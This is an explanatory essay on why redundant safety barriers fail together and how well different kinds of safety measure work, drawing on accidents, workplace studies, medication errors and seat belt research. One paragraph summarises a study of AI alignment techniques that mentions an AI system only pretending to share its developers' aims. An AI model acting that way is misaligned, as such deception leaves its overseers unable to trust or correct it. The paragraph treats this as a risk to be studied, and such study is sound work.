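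One danger of adding guards is that one of them may be a traitor. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a team of five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a guard, and a team of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance. The extra guards are worth having only if they stop enough outsiders, or catch enough traitors, to make up for this added risk. The usual calculations for redundant parts leave this danger out because a wall or a lock cannot decide to help a thief.

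The other danger is that each guard relies on the others and becomes less careful. Suppose a person checking alone misses 5 per cent of intruders. Two people who were equally careful and independent would together miss 0.25 per cent. But if each relaxes and misses 25 per cent, together they miss 6.25 per cent, which is worse than one careful person. People would have to become much less careful, each missing more than about 22 per cent, before adding a second checker did harm. A smaller lapse could still remove most of the benefit. Sagan also thought that organisations take more risks when they feel better protected, but that is a separate question with its own evidence.

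Three years after his article, US Air Force staff in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing of a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles before take-off. The crew member who made the last check looked only at the missiles under the other wing, none of which had warheads. Nobody realised where the weapons were for about 36 hours. Investigators found that discipline had declined generally, so trust in the other checks was probably only part of the cause.

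Sagan's argument is strongest where several people do the same dull task and rarely find anything wrong, as with the second signature that some hospitals require for potassium chloride. The argument is weaker where the second person does something different or cannot see the first person's answer.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that whoever made them used the right model and did the sums correctly. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what happens if that is false in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

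P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report usually gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The flawed cases then add 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

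If an engineer added another barrier and reduced the reported figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the real chance would still be about one in a million. Looking for flaws in the argument would be more useful.

The formula requires the chance of disaster given an unknown mistake, which nobody can measure. If an argument is flawed but the activity is harmless anyway, the flaw adds no danger. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning against trusting very small probabilities than as a way to calculate the correct probability.

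Physicists faced this problem when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. One answer was that any such black holes should evaporate at once. Another was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and dense stars that should have trapped any resulting black holes still exist. The second answer would hold even if the theory of evaporation were wrong. If each argument had one chance in a thousand of being wrong and the two were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a million. But the beta factor applies to arguments too, because physicists with the same training, reviewing one another's work, may overlook the same thing.

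On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London. The tank's gauge, which had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months, had stuck again, so the control room screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. The alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the delivery, but it lacked the padlock that held its test lever in the working position, and the staff did not know that the padlock mattered. The vapour exploded and injured 43 people.

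After the fire, British companies used layer of protection analysis to estimate how often their own tanks might overflow. The UK's Health and Safety Laboratory reviewed a sample of these studies in 2009 and found frequent problems. Some companies had not shown that their protective layers were independent of one another or of the event that started the sequence, and some gave little support for their human error figures.

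Mistakes of this kind can greatly change the estimated rate of accidents. If a gauge sticks during filling once in ten years and an analyst assumes the alarm catches nine in ten such cases, the analyst will calculate one overflow in a hundred years. But if the alarm reads from the stuck gauge, it catches none of them, and the true rate is one in ten years. Any later barrier reduces both rates, but the true one stays ten times higher. The review covered one kind of tank in one country, so it cannot show how often analysts elsewhere make the same mistake.

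### What restores independence

The most direct remedy is to build barriers that work on different principles, so that whatever defeats one is unlikely to defeat the other. In the hard-inputs example, both programs had trouble with the same tenth of cases. If each had trouble with a different tenth, they would never fail together, although each would still fail 1 per cent of the time. The covariance would be negative, and the pair would do better than two independent programs. Ghanem credits this result to Littlewood and Miller. It is a good reason to choose a second barrier that covers the weak points of the first, even if another candidate has a lower failure rate.

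Barriers that differ in some parts can still fail together because of the parts they share. American reactors of one common type have some emergency pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by steam turbines, so that a power cut cannot stop them all. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pumps of both types failed because of the same kind of packing, the material that seals the shaft. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, mentions the case in a handbook for risk analysts, but recommends against modelling such links explicitly because there is too little data. It accepts that this may lead analysts to underestimate the risk. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid varied equipment because crews who maintain several kinds may make more mistakes.

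A designer can look for shared weaknesses before choosing a combination. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) did this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. They judged each technique against seven conditions that could defeat it, such as a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques take few resources to add: training on human ratings, training on another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions. Debates between AI systems and direct changes to a system's internal workings clearly shared only one weakness, that good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on judgement, so it is more useful for deciding which combinations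 to test than for estimating how safe they are.

Separate teams help when one person might repeat a mistake. In May 1983 mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet in Miami and left the same oil seals off each one. Over the sea, the crew shut down one engine and then lost the other two. They restarted the first and landed safely with 172 people on board. American rules for twin-engine aircraft on long routes now generally require a different mechanic for each engine when both need the same work, or a second qualified person to supervise.

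Separation is less effective against mistakes in thinking, as the students in Virginia and California showed. Ghanem argues that the problem grows when organisations use the same AI model. A company that writes software and an outside firm that checks it may have different owners, managers and budgets but still rely on a model with the same blind spots. Nobody has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing software together. Having somebody else plant mistakes tests independence better than looking at the organisation chart. If the checker misses the writer's real mistakes more often than the planted ones, the two are not independent.

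Regular testing reveals hidden decay, and staggering the tests reveals shared faults sooner. If a crew tests two pumps once a year on the same day, a fault that disables both will stay hidden for six months on average. If the crew tests one pump in January and the other in July, the average falls to three months with no extra scheduled tests, provided that whoever finds one pump broken checks the other at once.

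But testing cannot prove independence at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue this about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion uses. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 billion trials without a joint failure, or some 950 years at one trial a second. Designers who claim such figures are therefore assuming independence, however thorough their tests have been.

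They can still arrange for disagreement to have a safe result. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 in which two programs ran on different processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the pilots used a backup procedure. Swedish railways also used two programs in the Gothenburg area, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither system had to determine which program was right. Only a mistake that both programs made in the same way could go undetected, and the experiments suggest that this is the main remaining risk.

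There is less evidence on how much these remedies reduce accidents. The air-cooled generator at Fukushima saved two reactors, but it is a single case, and the higher ground also helped. The wide differences between oil and gas installations suggest that design and maintenance can change the shared fraction. In the American reactor records that Ma and colleagues review, common-cause failures became much less frequent between 1980 and 1997. Regulators and plant owners paid more attention to such failures in those years, but they also changed many other things, and the records do not show which change was responsible.

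## Whether measures nearer the source protect more

Because similar barriers often fail together, an organisation has to think about which barriers to use as well as how many. Many employers decide with the *hierarchy of controls*, which ranks measures against workplace hazards. The best-known version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American research agency. A factory that wants to protect its painters from fumes could work down the five levels like this:

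1. *Eliminate* the hazard: buy parts that need no painting.
2. *Substitute* something safer: use water-based paint.
3. Add *engineering controls*: fit a hood that draws the fumes away.
4. Add *administrative controls*: train the painters and limit their hours in the spray room.
5. Provide *personal protective equipment*: give the painters respirators.

*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) sets out the assumptions behind such rankings. People come to harm through exposure to hazards, so removing the hazard should work best. People also make mistakes, so a measure that doesn't rely on their behaviour should work better than one that does. Measures near the top are usually harder to introduce, which is why employers often choose from the bottom.

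The ranking combines three comparisons that can give different answers:

- *Early or late*: where in the error-to-harm chain the measure acts.
- *Passive or active*: whether it works by itself or needs somebody to act each time.
- *Strong or weak*: how much harm it prevents.

In the paint shop, buying finished parts is better than using respirators on all three counts. It acts early, requires nothing of the painters and removes the fumes completely, while a respirator acts at the last moment and works only if the painter wears it properly.

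Vaccination protected children from polio better than closing swimming pools did, although it acted later, after exposure to the virus. A child kept away from pools and crowds on 95 days out of 100 was still exposed on the other five, while a few visits to a clinic protected the child every day. American cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955, when the vaccine came into general use, to fewer than 6,000 two years later.

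Sanitation, an even earlier measure, may have made polio worse. Many epidemiologists think cleaner water and better sewers delayed infection from infancy, when the mother's antibodies still gave some protection, to an age when the virus was more likely to cause paralysis.

Haddon concluded that planners should judge every measure by how much it reduces the damage to society. He didn't rule out measures aimed at individuals, but he wanted them judged the same way.

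### The biggest cause may not be the best target

In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Susan Baker and Haddon rejected the assumption, which planners often make, that the most important cause of a problem deserves the most effort. They did so although they knew how much drinking contributed to deaths on the road. In the studies they cited, between half and three quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking.

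Their reason was that a major cause may be hard to change. Suppose that alcohol contributes to half of all road deaths and that a campaign persuades one drunk driver in twenty to stay at home. The campaign prevents at most 2.5 per cent of deaths. A crash barrier or padded dashboard that saves one victim in twenty, whatever caused the crash, prevents 5 per cent. Baker and Haddon pointed out that airbags and good guardrails protect people when the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, and when a tyre bursts or the road is icy.

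An advantage of acting late is that many different errors lead to the same few kinds of impact, so a measure at the point of impact can cover them all, including errors nobody has studied. Removing the hazard also covers them all. Measures in between, such as a campaign against drink-driving, often deal with only one route to the accident.

Baker and Haddon also objected to the saying that a measure is worth it if it saves just one life. If the same money could save two lives elsewhere, spending it on that measure means one more person dies.

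### Seat belts, starter locks and airbags

In the early 1970s most American cars had seat belts but few drivers wore them, so researchers could compare ways of getting drivers to use them. In one community served by two television cables, viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages urging them to wear belts, and viewers on the other did not. The messages did not increase belt use. Baker and Haddon estimated that showing the same campaign nationally would cost about $7 million.

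Manufacturers also fitted a buzzer and a light to 1972 models to remind people to buckle up. This had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around it. The 1974 models had a starter lock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts in the right order. About half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock.

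The television experiment is the better evidence, because the two groups lived in the same place and differed mainly in what they saw. People who bought a new car in 1974 may have differed from other drivers in ways that affected belt use. Still, the doubling is large enough to suggest that forcing a choice at the moment of driving works better than a reminder, although nearly half the drivers found a way to defeat the lock.

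Baker and Haddon preferred airbags because they require no action at all. But a passive measure can be weaker than an active one that people actually use. If *r* is the share of harm that a measure prevents, then

*r* = *a* × *u* × *e*

Here *a* is the share of the harm that the measure could affect, *u* is the share of those cases in which it is in place and in use, and *e* is the share of harm it prevents when in use. The American road safety agency later estimated that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45 per cent, and that an airbag reduces an unbelted driver's risk by about 14 per cent.

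If a quarter of drivers wear belts, belts prevent about 11 per cent of drivers' deaths (0.25 × 0.45), less than the 14 per cent that airbags would prevent if every car had one. If half wear them, belts prevent about 22 per cent. Belts prevent more deaths than airbags once about 31 per cent of drivers wear them. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because drivers who don't wear belts tend to have more and worse crashes.

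Drivers hated the starter lock, and in October 1974 Congress stopped regulators from requiring it. More than nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear belts, after most states made belts compulsory and the police enforced the rule. Such laws are administrative controls, near the bottom of the hierarchy, yet belt use rose much further under them than it had with the engineered lock. That rise took decades, though, while the lock had an effect within months.

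### What studies of workplaces found

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) tested the hierarchy much more broadly in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review published by the Campbell Collaboration, which assembles evidence on social programmes. They combined 100 studies of 120 safety measures. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and rated about a third of the 100 as high quality.

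The table gives their main estimates as odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means fewer injuries than in the comparison group. When injuries are rare, a ratio of 0.60 means about 40 per cent fewer injuries. If the range includes 1, chance alone could explain the result.

| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons and lectures | Up to 1 year | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 |
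| Group discussion and counselling | Up to 1 year | 0.67 | 0.38–1.21 |
| Inspection and enforcement | 1 to 3 years | 0.95 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
| Measures for both individuals and the organisation | Up to 1 year | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |

Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that the evidence agreed with the hierarchy. Engineering controls had the largest effects, especially if workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Training did little by itself, though they cautioned that it could still be essential alongside other measures. They also noted that laws and inspections can prevent many injuries even if their effects are small, because they reach so many workplaces.

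The contrast between engineering and teaching is large, but most of the estimates come from non-randomised studies. The randomised trials gave weaker results. The odds ratio was 0.72 in the only trial of an engineering control that counted injuries, 0.99 for enforcement and 0.88 for combined measures, and the uncertainty range for each includes 1. Employers often introduce new equipment where accidents have been unusually frequent, and accidents in such places tend to fall anyway. For example, before a paper mill redesigned a production line, accidents in that department were about six times as frequent as in the comparison department.

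Dyreborg and colleagues also define "engineering controls" more broadly than NIOSH does. They include a second pair of gloves for surgeons, which cut the odds of a perforation by about two thirds, and a new uniform for New York firefighters. After the uniform was introduced, leg burns fell by 85 per cent, but head burns, which it could not affect, also fell by 40 per cent. Gloves and uniforms are personal protective equipment, so in NIOSH's version these successes would support the lowest-ranked category.

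Few of the review's studies compared removing a hazard completely with putting a barrier around it, so the review is a poor test of whether early measures protect more than late ones. It is more informative about measures that work without anyone having to make a new decision each time.

The clearest case is safer needles for hospital staff, which have a sheath or other device that covers the point after use. In one study, injuries fell by 51 per cent after the hospital introduced these needles and removed the ordinary ones. In a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by only 22 per cent. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, but a measure probably protects less when staff can ignore it.

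Equipment for lifting patients shows a similar pattern. Injuries fell by 44 per cent in three care homes that installed ceiling lifts. Two other institutions brought in mobile lifts and a policy against lifting by hand, but staff rarely used the lifts. Recorded injuries fell in one institution and did not change in the other. Dyreborg and colleagues thought the fall probably reflected unreported injuries, because each unit now had to pay for its own injuries.

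In West Virginia logging, companies that replaced some chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines had much lower odds of injury than other companies (odds ratio 0.27). A state programme of training, site visits and incentives showed no effect (odds ratio 1.00), though with a range of 0.44 to 2.27.

However, the average for passive measures doesn't show how much better they are than active ones. In controlled studies, passive engineering controls had a combined odds ratio of 0.31. In studies that followed injuries over time, the figures were 0.58 for passive controls and 0.55 for active ones. These two figures are almost the same, except that the passive estimate was more precise, but Dyreborg and colleagues interpreted them as a sign that passive controls were stronger.

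### When training and rules worked

Some measures from the lower levels did well. The Swedish telephone company Televerket tried four ways of reducing road accidents among its drivers:

| Measure at Televerket | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety campaign | 1.39 | 0.96–2.01 |
| Group bonus for fewer accidents | 0.72 | 0.53–0.96 |
| Driver training | 0.60 | 0.43–0.83 |
| Group discussions | 0.53 | 0.36–0.77 |

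The training took nearly eight hours, mostly in real traffic, with practice in a car that simulated skidding. In the discussions, small groups of drivers talked about the problems they met and what to do about them. The company had agreed to act on their suggestions, so some of the benefit may have come from changes it made afterwards. The campaign covered many of the same dangers but seems to have had no effect. All four measures involved drivers' behaviour, yet their results differed widely.

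A Norwegian metalworks had even more success with eye protection. It made goggles or glasses compulsory and dismissed workers who still refused after two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93 per cent, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. Protective equipment worked well there because nearly everybody wore it. The study had no comparison group, but other changes are unlikely to explain such a large and sudden fall.

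The effect of laws also depended on what they required. After American law required safer needles in hospitals, needle injuries fell by about a third. A rule requiring training in surface mines did not consistently reduce injuries. If the training does not prevent injuries, enforcing the rule more strictly is unlikely to help.

These results come from a literature of uneven quality that has improved little since. *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), which RAND Europe researchers wrote for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, examined 53 reviews published since 2015. Most reviews that judged the quality of their studies found it mainly poor or moderate. Many studies measured knowledge or attitudes without checking whether fewer people got hurt. A worker who scores well on a test after a safety course may behave as before, so such studies cannot show whether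 the hierarchy ranks training correctly.

### Why the ranking fitted hospitals poorly

Liberati and colleagues studied how the hierarchy applied to medicine. Clinical teams in four British hospitals had searched for hazards before anything went wrong and planned 42 measures against them. Two of the researchers independently sorted these measures into NIOSH's levels. They agreed on about six in seven and settled the rest by discussion.

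Thirty-five of the 42 controls were administrative, a type ranked as weak in the hierarchy. They included a trolley stocked for treating sepsis (the body's dangerous overreaction to infection), clearer roles and twice-daily meetings. Six were engineering controls, such as software that blocked a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. No team eliminated a hazard, and only one made a substitution, replacing several devices for preventing blood clots with one standard pump.

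One reading is that hospitals choose easy measures over good ones. Liberati and colleagues thought the ranking might be at fault instead, for three reasons:

- *Labels hide quality.* "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation for a whole team.
- *Fit matters.* If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment.
- *Support matters.* A measure may fail if senior doctors ignore it, whatever its rank.

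Televerket's results support the first point, since hands-on training and a campaign had very different effects. Liberati and colleagues showed that hospitals rarely use the upper levels. But they did not measure how well any of the 42 measures worked, so they could not show that the lower levels are good enough.

Two of the hospitals were trying to recognise and treat sepsis or blood clots in time. A hospital cannot eliminate sepsis the way a factory can stop using a solvent, so its measures have to rely on staff noticing the signs and acting. Ranking those measures as weak is of little use if no stronger one exists.

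The distinction between passive and active measures is also harder to apply in hospitals. Haddon's definition depends on what the person at risk has to do, so every measure the staff adopt is passive for an unconscious patient, even a nurse's check of a label. For preventing errors, it is more useful to ask whether anybody has to remember the measure each time.

### Where medication errors get caught

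Drug errors allow a closer test of whether early measures protect more than late ones, because each dose passes through a hospital in a fixed sequence: a doctor orders it, somebody copies the order, the pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced errors through these stages in 11 units of two Boston hospitals. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Systems analysis of adverse drug events* (2011), the researchers found the errors by reading charts, interviewing staff and collecting voluntary reports. They counted only errors that injured a patient or could have done so.

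| Stage | Errors per 100 | Share caught in time | Errors that reached the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 39 | About half | 20 |
| Staff copy the order | 12 | About a third | 8 |
| Pharmacy dispenses it | 11 | About a third | 7 |
| Nurse gives it | 38 | Almost none | 38 |

Errors made early pass more people who might notice them. Pharmacists and nurses caught about half of the ordering errors, but nobody was in place to catch a nurse's error in giving the drug. Such errors therefore made up about half of the 73 that reached a patient, though they were only 38 per cent of all errors.

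The shares depend on how researchers count errors. *Percent of medication errors occurring within the four stages*, an American government table that also draws on a companion study, gives ranges of 39 to 49 per cent for ordering and 26 to 38 per cent for giving the drug. Even if giving the drug accounts for only 26 per cent of all errors, it accounts for about 38 per cent of those that reach the patient. The study probably missed many errors, such as a wrong dose that a nurse noticed and corrected without telling anyone.

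Preventing ten ordering errors would keep only about five from reaching patients, because later checks would catch the rest. Preventing ten errors at the bedside would keep nearly all ten from reaching patients, because few checks remain at that stage. If both measures cost the same, the later one is the better choice, contrary to a simple preference for early measures.

Hospitals have since tried measures at both ends. With *computerised ordering*, doctors choose drugs and doses on a screen instead of writing them by hand, and the computer can warn of an allergy or an excessive dose. David Bates and colleagues reported in 1998 that serious errors that nobody caught fell by 55 per cent, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, after one of the Boston hospitals introduced it. Injuries from preventable errors fell by only 17 per cent, which could have been chance. Most of the improvement was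 in errors that reached patients but did no harm.

Changing the start of a process can also disrupt what comes later. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh installed computerised ordering in six days, and in 2005 Yong Han and colleagues reported that the death rate among children transferred there had risen from 2.8 to 6.6 per cent. Staff had previously prepared drugs while the ambulance was on its way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived. A children's hospital in Seattle prepared more carefully for the same system and found no rise in deaths, so the way the Pittsburgh hospital introduced it probably mattered more than the software.

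At the other end, *bar-code checking* gives nurses a safeguard they lacked. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and a computer warns if they don't match the order. Eric Poon and colleagues (2010) watched staff give about 14,000 doses in a Boston hospital. Leaving aside doses given early or late, nurses made errors with 11.5 per cent of doses on units without the system and 6.8 per cent on units with it. Errors that could have caused injury fell by about half.

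Bar-code scanning relies on equipment, but it is still an active measure because nurses have to do it each time. Ross Koppel and colleagues found in 2008 that nurses in several hospitals got around it, for example by scanning a spare copy of a patient's bar code instead of the wristband. They often had a reason, such as a damaged label or a patient sleeping on the wristband. A hospital that fixes these problems could prevent more errors without buying a better system.

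### The surgical checklist

Checklists rank near the bottom of the hierarchy, yet the World Health Organization's surgical checklist produced some of the most striking results in patient safety. It has 19 items, which staff read aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and check whether the patient has had antibiotics and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for.

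Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 on nearly 8,000 operations in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals adopted the surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and serious complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Many health services then made the checklist compulsory.

In Ontario, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found much smaller improvements when they compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could explain both changes. The data on deaths were consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds to a 3 per cent rise, which rules out a benefit as large as the one Haynes and colleagues had found.

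The checklist probably did not cause all of the earlier improvement. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and staff completed all six in 57 per cent of operations, up from 34 per cent. Even if completing all six prevented every death, that increase would have reduced deaths by about a third, but deaths fell by nearly half. Other items on the list may have helped, but so may the researchers' attention, and the study had no comparison group.

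Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. But a team can tick every box without listening, and the province had made the checklist compulsory with little training or support. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals gives some reason to think that how hospitals introduce the checklist matters. Departments received training, then began using the checklist at different times, in random order. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that the complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent.

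How much a checklist protects therefore depends on how people use it. In the formula for *r*, the value of *u* depends on whether the surgeon pauses and whether the nurse feels able to speak up, and a signed form is poor evidence of either.

### Which comparison the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for preferring measures that don't require a new decision each time. Vaccination, needles that staff cannot swap for the old kind, and tree-cutting machines all kept working when people were busy or careless. These measures have an advantage because they are used more consistently, so the advantage shrinks when nearly everyone uses the measure that does require a decision. Where most drivers wear seat belts, the belts save more lives than airbags, and the Norwegian metalworks prevented most eye injuries with protective equipment, which ranks lowest in the hierarchy.

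There is much less support for a general rule that early measures protect more than late ones. Removing a hazard protects against every error that could release it, and Haddon's argument for acting early is sound where a release would overwhelm any later measure. But for ordinary injuries and drug errors, the best place to intervene depends on what already protects people further along. Sakharov's advice to act as early as practicable is reasonable for a machine that is still being designed, but a hospital whose pharmacists already check its orders may gain more from a measure at the bedside.

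The evidence does not support labelling whole types of measure strong or weak. Administrative controls include both Televerket's campaign, which achieved nothing, and its group discussions, after which the odds of an accident fell by almost half. The hierarchy is still a good order in which to look for options, because people tend to think of training first and may never ask whether they need the hazard. Choosing between the options requires estimating how many cases each one covers, how often people will use it and how well it works when used.

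## Whether added protection leads people to take more risk

Estimates of how well a safety measure works usually assume that people will behave as they did before. But a driver who feels protected by a seat belt may drive faster, and a family may build on land it would have avoided before the town put up a flood wall. Researchers call this response *risk compensation*. It matters most for measures late in the error-to-harm chain, which reduce the harm but leave the hazard in place. If people take more risks because they feel protected, there will be more accidents than the designers expected, a problem that removing the hazard altogether avoids.

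### When a measure backfires

The total harm is the number of accidents multiplied by the average harm in each. Suppose that a measure reduces the harm per accident by a share *s*, and that people respond by having a share *i* more accidents. Total harm rises only if

(1 + *i*) × (1 − *s*) > 1

A measure that halves the harm per accident therefore backfires only if accidents more than double.

Seat belts cut the risk of dying in a crash by about 45 per cent. If drivers had 10 per cent more crashes after they started wearing them, deaths would still fall by about 40 per cent, because 1.1 × 0.55 is about 0.6. Crashes would have to rise by 82 per cent to cancel the benefit. A smaller rise would cancel the benefit of a weaker measure. If a padded dashboard prevented 10 per cent of deaths in crashes but made drivers crash 20 per cent more often (both figures are invented), deaths would rise by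 8 per cent, because 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08.

Pedestrians don't have the protection that car occupants have, so any increase in dangerous driving harms them. Researchers who suspect risk compensation therefore check whether deaths have risen among people outside the car.

Leonard Evans, a physicist who studied traffic safety at General Motors, compared what engineers expect of a measure with what it achieves in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

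actual reduction in harm = (1 + *b*) × expected reduction

Here *b* describes how people respond to the added protection. It is zero if they don't change their behaviour, −1 if their response cancels the whole benefit, and below −1 if the measure ends up doing more harm than good. It can also be positive, for example if fastening a belt reminds drivers that they might crash and they drive more carefully. In the seat belt example, *b* is about −0.12.

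Evans found cases across most of this range. In one experiment, drivers decided when to pull out in front of an oncoming car. Stronger acceleration in their own car added half a second to their safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps.

In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. The taxis with the brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no overall difference, although another researcher had predicted that the brakes would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes. Evans thought the brakes still did some good, because the extra crashes were less severe than the ones they prevented.

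Evans's clearest example of a safety measure backfiring was the painted pedestrian crossing. Over five years, drivers hit 177 people on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even allowing for this, pedestrians were hit about twice as often on them. Evans suggested that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. But the crossings to be painted were not chosen at random, so they may have been on more dangerous stretches of road.

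### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

The American economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim that people cancel out safety measures by taking more risk. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without such devices.

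In 1975 Peltzman tested this against accident data. He estimated how the death rate had varied with income, drinking, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors before the rules, and used the result to predict what the later rate would have been without them. The actual rate was about the same as his prediction. Fewer car occupants died than predicted, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he said the finding he could put forward "most confidently" was that the rules had not affected the death rate.

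Peltzman's conclusion depends entirely on his prediction of the death rate without the rules. If that rate would have been 20 per cent higher than he predicted, the devices worked as engineers expected and his method could not show it. H. C. Joksch reconstructed the equations in an exchange with Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He also argued that Peltzman had chosen some factors arbitrarily and left out important ones.

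Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists among the people killed outside cars. The number of motorcycles was growing quickly, so more motorcyclists would have died even if car drivers had not changed their behaviour. When Robertson allowed for this and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the results suggested that the rules had reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers did compensate somewhat by taking more risk, but that the benefit of the safety devices was much larger.

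Energy-absorbing steering columns also probably didn't make anyone drive faster, since few drivers would have known they had one. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "primitive" and said he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He still defended the theory, and said the remaining dispute was about how large the response is in each case. His critics mostly agree that this is what remains in dispute.

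### What seat belt laws did to driving

Seat belt laws allowed a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. For *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav collected figures for 1983 to 1997 on belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

States where more people wore seat belts had more occupant deaths per mile driven, probably because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. A simple comparison between states would therefore have been misleading, so Cohen and Einav looked at changes within each state and used only the part of the change in belt use that the laws could explain. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and a weaker law raised it by about 11.

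With this method, a 1 per cent increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13 per cent. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly. Only about 5,000 people in these groups died each year, compared with 35,000 car occupants, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed, but not one large enough to cancel the benefit of belts.

Cohen and Einav calculated that raising seat belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. One explanation is that cautious people were the most willing to obey seat belt laws and had fewer crashes in which a belt could save them. Careless driving is a less likely explanation, because it should also have killed more pedestrians.

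Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with another 22 years of data. The stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, and most estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. A few showed an increase, mainly when the researchers gave more weight to states with larger populations and looked at states that had switched from a weak law to a strict one. These results are consistent with some compensation, but not with the complete offset that Peltzman reported.

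Studies of individual drivers disagree. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a researcher's column in ISHN, describes a Dutch experiment with people who normally refused to wear seat belts. When they wore one at the experimenter's request, they drove faster and followed other cars more closely. But when Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers who compared its drivers with those in Nova Scotia found no such change. The Newfoundland study more closely reflects the effect of a law because it was based on ordinary traffic.

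The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a more extreme theory, that people accept a fixed level of risk and adjust their driving to return to it. If this were true, *b* would always be −1, and seat belt laws would not have reduced deaths.

### Cyclists and helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. Eighteen studies did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without, for example by drinking less alcohol before they rode.

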